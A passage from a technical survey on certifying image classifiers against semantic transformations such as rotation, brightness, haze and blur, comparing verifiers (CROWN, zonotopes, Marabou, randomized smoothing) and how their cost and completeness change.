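All the proofs above are deterministic, so if the verifier and its arithmetic are correct, the property holds for every input in the set. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives up some of that certainty for tighter bounds. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the ball and records the lowest and highest pre-activation of each neuron. It then draws CROWN's lines for these sampled ranges. The sampled range always lies inside the true one, so the lines are tighter, but they may not hold for inputs the sample missed.

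In a small example with four ReLUs, the true minimum output is −33.0. CROWN gives a lower bound of −42, and PT-LiRPA, using 10,000 samples, gives −34.4. On larger networks, Marzari and colleagues report certified radii up to 3.62 times those of deterministic verifiers, with at least 99% confidence.

What that confidence covers depends on which of two theorems one uses. The weaker theorem needs no assumptions about how the neuron's values are distributed. For a single neuron, n samples give confidence ψ that the range is right for at least a fraction R of the ball, where

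n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R

With ψ = 0.99 and R = 0.999, this takes 4,603 samples, and covering all neurons at once takes more. Adversarial examples are usually rare, so all of them could lie in the remaining 0.1% of inputs. The guarantee may be good enough for random sensor noise, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the worst input.

The stronger theorem covers every input in the ball. To do this, the method widens each sampled range by an estimate of how far the true extreme lies beyond the sampled one, based on the spacing of the most extreme samples. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 2mp for m neurons, where p controls the widening. The guarantee requires the sampled values to follow a particular kind of distribution near their extremes, which the method doesn't verify. The widening also grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. For 99% confidence with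 1,000 neurons, p must be 0.000005, so the ranges stay tight only if the two most extreme samples are very close together.

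## Which verifiers can follow a transformation layer

Mohapatra and colleagues claim that any L_p-norm verifier can use their transformation layers. This is nearly right for haze and colour changes. For rotation, most verifiers need extra help, and some run on the layer but prove no more than they could on a pixel box.

### Four conditions

A verifier makes good use of a transformation layer if:

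1. it accepts the parameter set as its input set;
2. it has sound bounds for every operation in the transformation, or accepts bounds that the user supplies;
3. it supports the way the layer connects parameters to pixels;
4. it keeps the dependence of all pixels on the same parameters.

The first three conditions determine whether the verifier runs and gives sound proofs. The last determines whether the layer makes its bounds any tighter.

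The parameter set is usually a box, which nearly every verifier accepts, but simplifying a transformation can change the shape of the set. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds a brightness change b to each pixel value x and then multiplies the sum by a contrast factor s. The result, sx + sb, contains a product of two parameters. Substituting u = sb gives sx + u, which is affine, but the allowed pairs (s, u) no longer fill a rectangle. If b lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and s between 0.8 and 1.2, they fill a trapezium with |u| ≤ 0.1s. A verifier that accepts linear constraints between its inputs can use the trapezium exactly. One that accepts only boxes must let u reach 0.12 for every s, which at s = 0.8 means a brightness change of 0.15. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's older property format could not express linear arithmetic constraints, which was one reason for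 the new version in 2026.

A change of parameter can also remove an operation that a verifier doesn't support. Paterson and colleagues model contrast as (x − 0.5t)/(1 − t), clipped to the valid range. They used Marabou only for haze and relied on testing for contrast and blur. But substituting s = 1/(1 − t) turns the contrast formula into s(x − 0.5) + 0.5, which is affine in s. The range of t from 0 to 0.5 becomes a range of s from 1 to 2, so a ReLU layer can reproduce this contrast change exactly. A similar substitution generally doesn't work for Gaussian blur, because the kernel weights depend on the width of the blur through several different exponentials.

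Unsupported operations exclude some verifiers in practice. Two of the 2026 competitors, Bright and nnenum, are built for ReLU networks. Both entered the aircraft taxiing benchmark, which has a ReLU generator, but not the shear benchmark, whose generator ends in sigmoids.

To handle a transformation layer in convolutional networks, Mohapatra and colleagues had to modify the convolution blocks so that each neuron could have its own weights and bias. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, but a transformation layer needs different weights for each pixel because the weights depend on the original image.

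### Running and gaining precision

In the two-ReLU example from the Semantify-NN section, with x1 = x2 = t, the transformation layer raises CROWN's bound from −0.5 to the exact 0.5 but leaves the interval bound unchanged. The Wong–Kolter dual and zonotopes improve as much as CROWN. In the zonotope, t is a single noise symbol shared by both pixels, so it cancels in x1 − x2. The semidefinite relaxation's bound rises from 0.09 to 0.5.

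A CROWN-type tool can still lose the benefit with some settings. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden neurons' limits with interval arithmetic, so in the example it places x1 − x2 between −2 and 2, although the difference is always 0. It then has to relax the second ReLU with a chord, and the bound falls back to −0.5. Merging the affine transformation with the classifier's first layer, where possible, fixes this.

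Splitting the parameter range also helps interval methods, but it may not help enough. FGV plateaued on CIFAR-10 rotations, and it plateaued again when Cohen and colleagues scaled the images by up to 1%, this time at 24% of images certified, compared with 75% for Super-DeepG.

### The verifiers compared

In the table below, a verifier represents a transformation exactly if it adds no images that the transformation cannot produce, even if it relaxes the classifier's own ReLUs. "Affine changes" include unclipped haze and brightness, and blur with the kernel weights as parameters. "Colour" refers to the ReLU formulas for hue, saturation and lightness. "No known test" marks combinations with no known published experiment.

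| Verifier | Represents exactly | Needs an enclosure | Evidence with transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Affine changes, if merged with the first layer | Everything else, which becomes a pixel box | Rotation, scaling and shearing with FGV |
| CROWN-type tools | Affine changes | Clipping and colour at each bend; rotation | Colour and rotation with Semantify-NN; geometric changes with DeepG and Super-DeepG |
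| Wong–Kolter dual | Affine changes | Clipping and colour at each bend; rotation | No known test |
| Zonotopes | Affine changes | Clipping and colour at each bend; rotation; sigmoids | Generators with DeepZ, PyRAT and CORA; no known test for rotation formulas |
| Star sets | Affine changes; clipping and colour by splitting | Rotation; sigmoids | Generators with nnenum; no known test for rotation formulas |
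| Semidefinite methods | Affine changes | Clipping and colour; rotation | No known test |
| Mixed-integer and SMT tools | Affine changes, clipping and colour | Rotation; sigmoids | Haze and generators with Marabou; geometric changes with VENUS |
| α,β-CROWN | Affine changes; clipping and colour by splitting | Rotation; sigmoids | Blur kernels, added fires and generators; no known test of rotation with branch and bound |

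A star set is a zonotope whose noise symbols must also satisfy linear constraints. These constraints let a tool such as nnenum split the set where a ReLU's input is zero and handle each part exactly. An SMT tool such as Marabou searches over the ReLUs' states and solves the linear constraints that remain.

Every verifier in the table needs an enclosure for rotation, but the way to supply it differs. Super-DeepG uses a custom first layer, while a mixed-integer tool can treat the pixels as extra inputs and add the enclosure's linear bounds as constraints, as Batten and colleagues did.

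A tool that accepts only boxes as input can still use a slightly looser form of this enclosure. If a pixel lies between aθ + b and aθ + b + w for every angle θ in the range, it can be written as aθ + b + ws, where s is a new input between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary affine layer with one extra input per pixel. It keeps the common slope and loses precision only where the original upper and lower lines were not parallel. Zonotope tools could therefore verify rotations without new code, although nobody appears to have tried this.

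The missing test of the Wong–Kolter dual matters little, since on an affine or ReLU transformation it should behave just like Fast-Lin.

The semidefinite row is harder to predict. Affine changes should be easy, because merging them with the first layer replaces thousands of pixel inputs with a few parameters. Clipping would add two neurons per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the semidefinite matrix becomes impractical at around 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN avoids the large matrix, but its main advantage comes from exploiting the shape of an L_2 ball, which is just an interval when there is only one parameter. An affine layer turns that interval into a line segment in pixel space, which a ball encloses very loosely. The later affine-image version would represent the segment exactly.

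SDP-CROWN seems better suited to L_2 balls of latent variables, but it supports only ReLU networks, and many image generators end in sigmoids. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) also takes semidefinite methods beyond norm balls, to patch attacks. These attacks change the pixels in a small region directly, so they involve no transformation parameters.

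### When completeness survives

If the transformation consists of affine and ReLU layers, composing it with a ReLU network gives another ReLU network. A complete verifier remains complete on this network, and any counterexample is a parameter value that produces a real transformed image. For haze, Paterson and colleagues state that the network is robust up to a given haze level if and only if Marabou's constraints have no solution.

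They also used the proofs to check their faster tests. For two networks and 30 traffic-sign images, a binary search that tested one haze level at a time found the same thresholds as the proofs. This suggests that simple testing is often right for such a smooth change, but the sample is small, and they do not claim that the agreement holds elsewhere.

The extra ReLUs don't necessarily make the search much harder when there is only one parameter. A brightness layer for an MNIST image has 1,568 ReLUs, and each receives an affine function of the same number t, so it changes state at most once as t increases. At most 1,569 of the 2^1,568 combinations of states can therefore occur, one after another along the range of t. The classifier after the layer can still be hard to verify.

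A fixed enclosure of the transformation makes a complete verifier incomplete. Suppose two pixels, x1 and x2, both equal t² for t between 0 and 1, and the classifier's margin is 0.1 + x1 − x2. The pixels are always equal, so the true margin is always 0.1. The tightest pair of parallel lines bounds each pixel between t − 0.25 and t. At t = 0.5, this enclosure allows x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 0.5, which gives a margin of −0.15. A complete verifier will report this point as a counterexample, although no value of t produces it. Splitting the classifier's neurons cannot rule the point out, because the error is in the input set.

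The verifier should check a counterexample by running the real transformation at the returned parameter value. If the network misclassifies the resulting image, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, the verifier should return "unknown" or split the parameter range and compute new bounding lines for each piece. On a piece of width w, the two lines around t² are w²/4 apart. Halving the range reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the lower bound rises to 0.0375 and the property holds.

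In exact arithmetic, repeated splitting with new enclosures decides every case except possibly those where the smallest margin is exactly 0, when the search may run forever. This requires that the transformation is continuous and that the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink. If the smallest margin is positive, the bounds eventually become positive on every piece. If it is negative, testing points in ever smaller pieces eventually finds a failure. There is no useful general limit on the number of pieces, so in practice a time limit may still end the search with "unknown".

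### Certificates that return a pixel radius

Some certification methods take a single image rather than an input set, and return a radius within which the decision cannot change. Lipschitz certificates work this way, and so does randomized smoothing when the noise is added to the pixels.

A certified L_p radius is not expressed in terms of the transformation parameters, so placing the transformation layer in front of the network does not alone extend the certificate to them. For rotation, one could multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by the fastest rate at which the image changes with the angle. The resulting bound is sound, but it assumes that rotation always moves the image in the direction to which the network is most sensitive.

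Pixel radii can still cover a range of angles if enough of the balls overlap. Li and colleagues do this for rotation and scaling:

1. Transform the image at a set of sample angles.
2. Find a certified L_2 radius around each transformed image, and let R be the smallest of these radii.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the L_2 distance from any transformed image in the range to the nearest sample.
4. If M < R, the decision holds over the whole range.

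Any sound L_2 radius would work in the second step, and Li and colleagues get theirs from randomized smoothing. For the third step, they compute the distances on a much finer grid and add a Lipschitz margin to cover the angles between grid points, much as DeepG does for its lines. In one CIFAR-10 setting, they used 556 sample angles with 200 finer points in each gap. The finer points require only image transformations, so the classifier processes 556 images instead of about 111,000. Each image may need up to 10,000 noisy copies, although the procedure stops early when the answer is clear.

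### Smoothing over the parameters

For other transformations, Li and colleagues add the noise to the parameters instead of the pixels. To certify brightness, their smoothed classifier changes the brightness of its input by many random amounts and returns the most common prediction. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the decision holds for every brightness change b with

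|b| < (τ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to 0.38.

In this argument, the smoothed classifier receives an image that an attacker has already transformed and transforms it again. The proof works if the two transformations together equal a single transformation of the original image with a different parameter, a property that a deterministic verifier does not need. The parameters of two brightness changes add up, and so do those of two Gaussian blurs if the parameter is the squared width. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable.

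Rotation is not resolvable, because every rotation resamples the pixels. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore fall back on pixel noise and overlapping balls for rotation.

Smoothing scales to larger images than the deterministic methods do. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images at 224 by 224 pixels. On CIFAR-10 they certified 63.6% over the same range, compared with 10.6% for DeepG and at most 49.4% for Semantify-NN. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the gap to DeepG narrowed considerably, to 70.6% against 62.5%.

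These figures compare whole systems with different networks and different kinds of guarantee. The smoothed classifier is built around a specially trained network, and its certificate does not cover that network on its own. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%. For rotation, they black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes the corners where pixels enter and leave the picture. Cohen and colleagues left smoothing out of their comparison because they required deterministic guarantees.

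A Lipschitz argument can also work directly in the space of transformation parameters. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GeoRobust, which places a spatial transformer, a module that moves and resamples pixels, in front of the network and searches the transformation parameters for the worst combination of geometric changes. GeoRobust treats the network as a black box, so it can handle ImageNet-sized residual networks and vision transformers. It guarantees that the search converges to the worst case, but a search that stops after finitely many steps is a proof only if it has a valid Lipschitz constant for the spatial transformer and network together.

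### How the cost grows with the number of parameters

The number of boxes in a uniform split grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and so does the size of the grid that Super-DeepG needs inside each box. The last column of the table assumes 250 slices, the number Super-DeepG used for a one-degree MNIST rotation.

| Parameters | Boxes, 10 parts per range | Boxes, 100 parts per range | Grid cells inside one box, 250 slices per range |
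|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 977 billion |

With two parameters, the inner grid requires 49 million pixel evaluations for an MNIST image, which is feasible on a GPU, but five parameters would require too many.

Even the last column is too optimistic. In Cohen and colleagues' formula for several parameters, the error between grid points is a sum with one term per parameter. If all the terms are equally large, keeping the same total error with five parameters takes five times as many slices in each direction. The grid then has 1,250^5 cells, or about 3 quadrillion. Fitting the initial planes takes little computation by comparison, since ten samples give only 210 candidate planes with five parameters.

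These counts apply to uniform grids, but branch and bound often needs far fewer boxes. The number of parameters also matters much less when the transformation itself needs no splitting. For example, the 16-parameter bias fields in the 2022 competition were affine, so a verifier could represent them exactly without splitting.

Smoothing over the parameters requires no grid for resolvable transformations. Li and colleagues combined five parameters (blur, horizontal shift, vertical shift, brightness and contrast) and certified 32.8% of ImageNet test images without dividing any range. The ranges allowed shifts of up to 10 pixels and changes of up to 20% in brightness and contrast. Adding rotation requires a grid of sample angles, because rotation is not resolvable.
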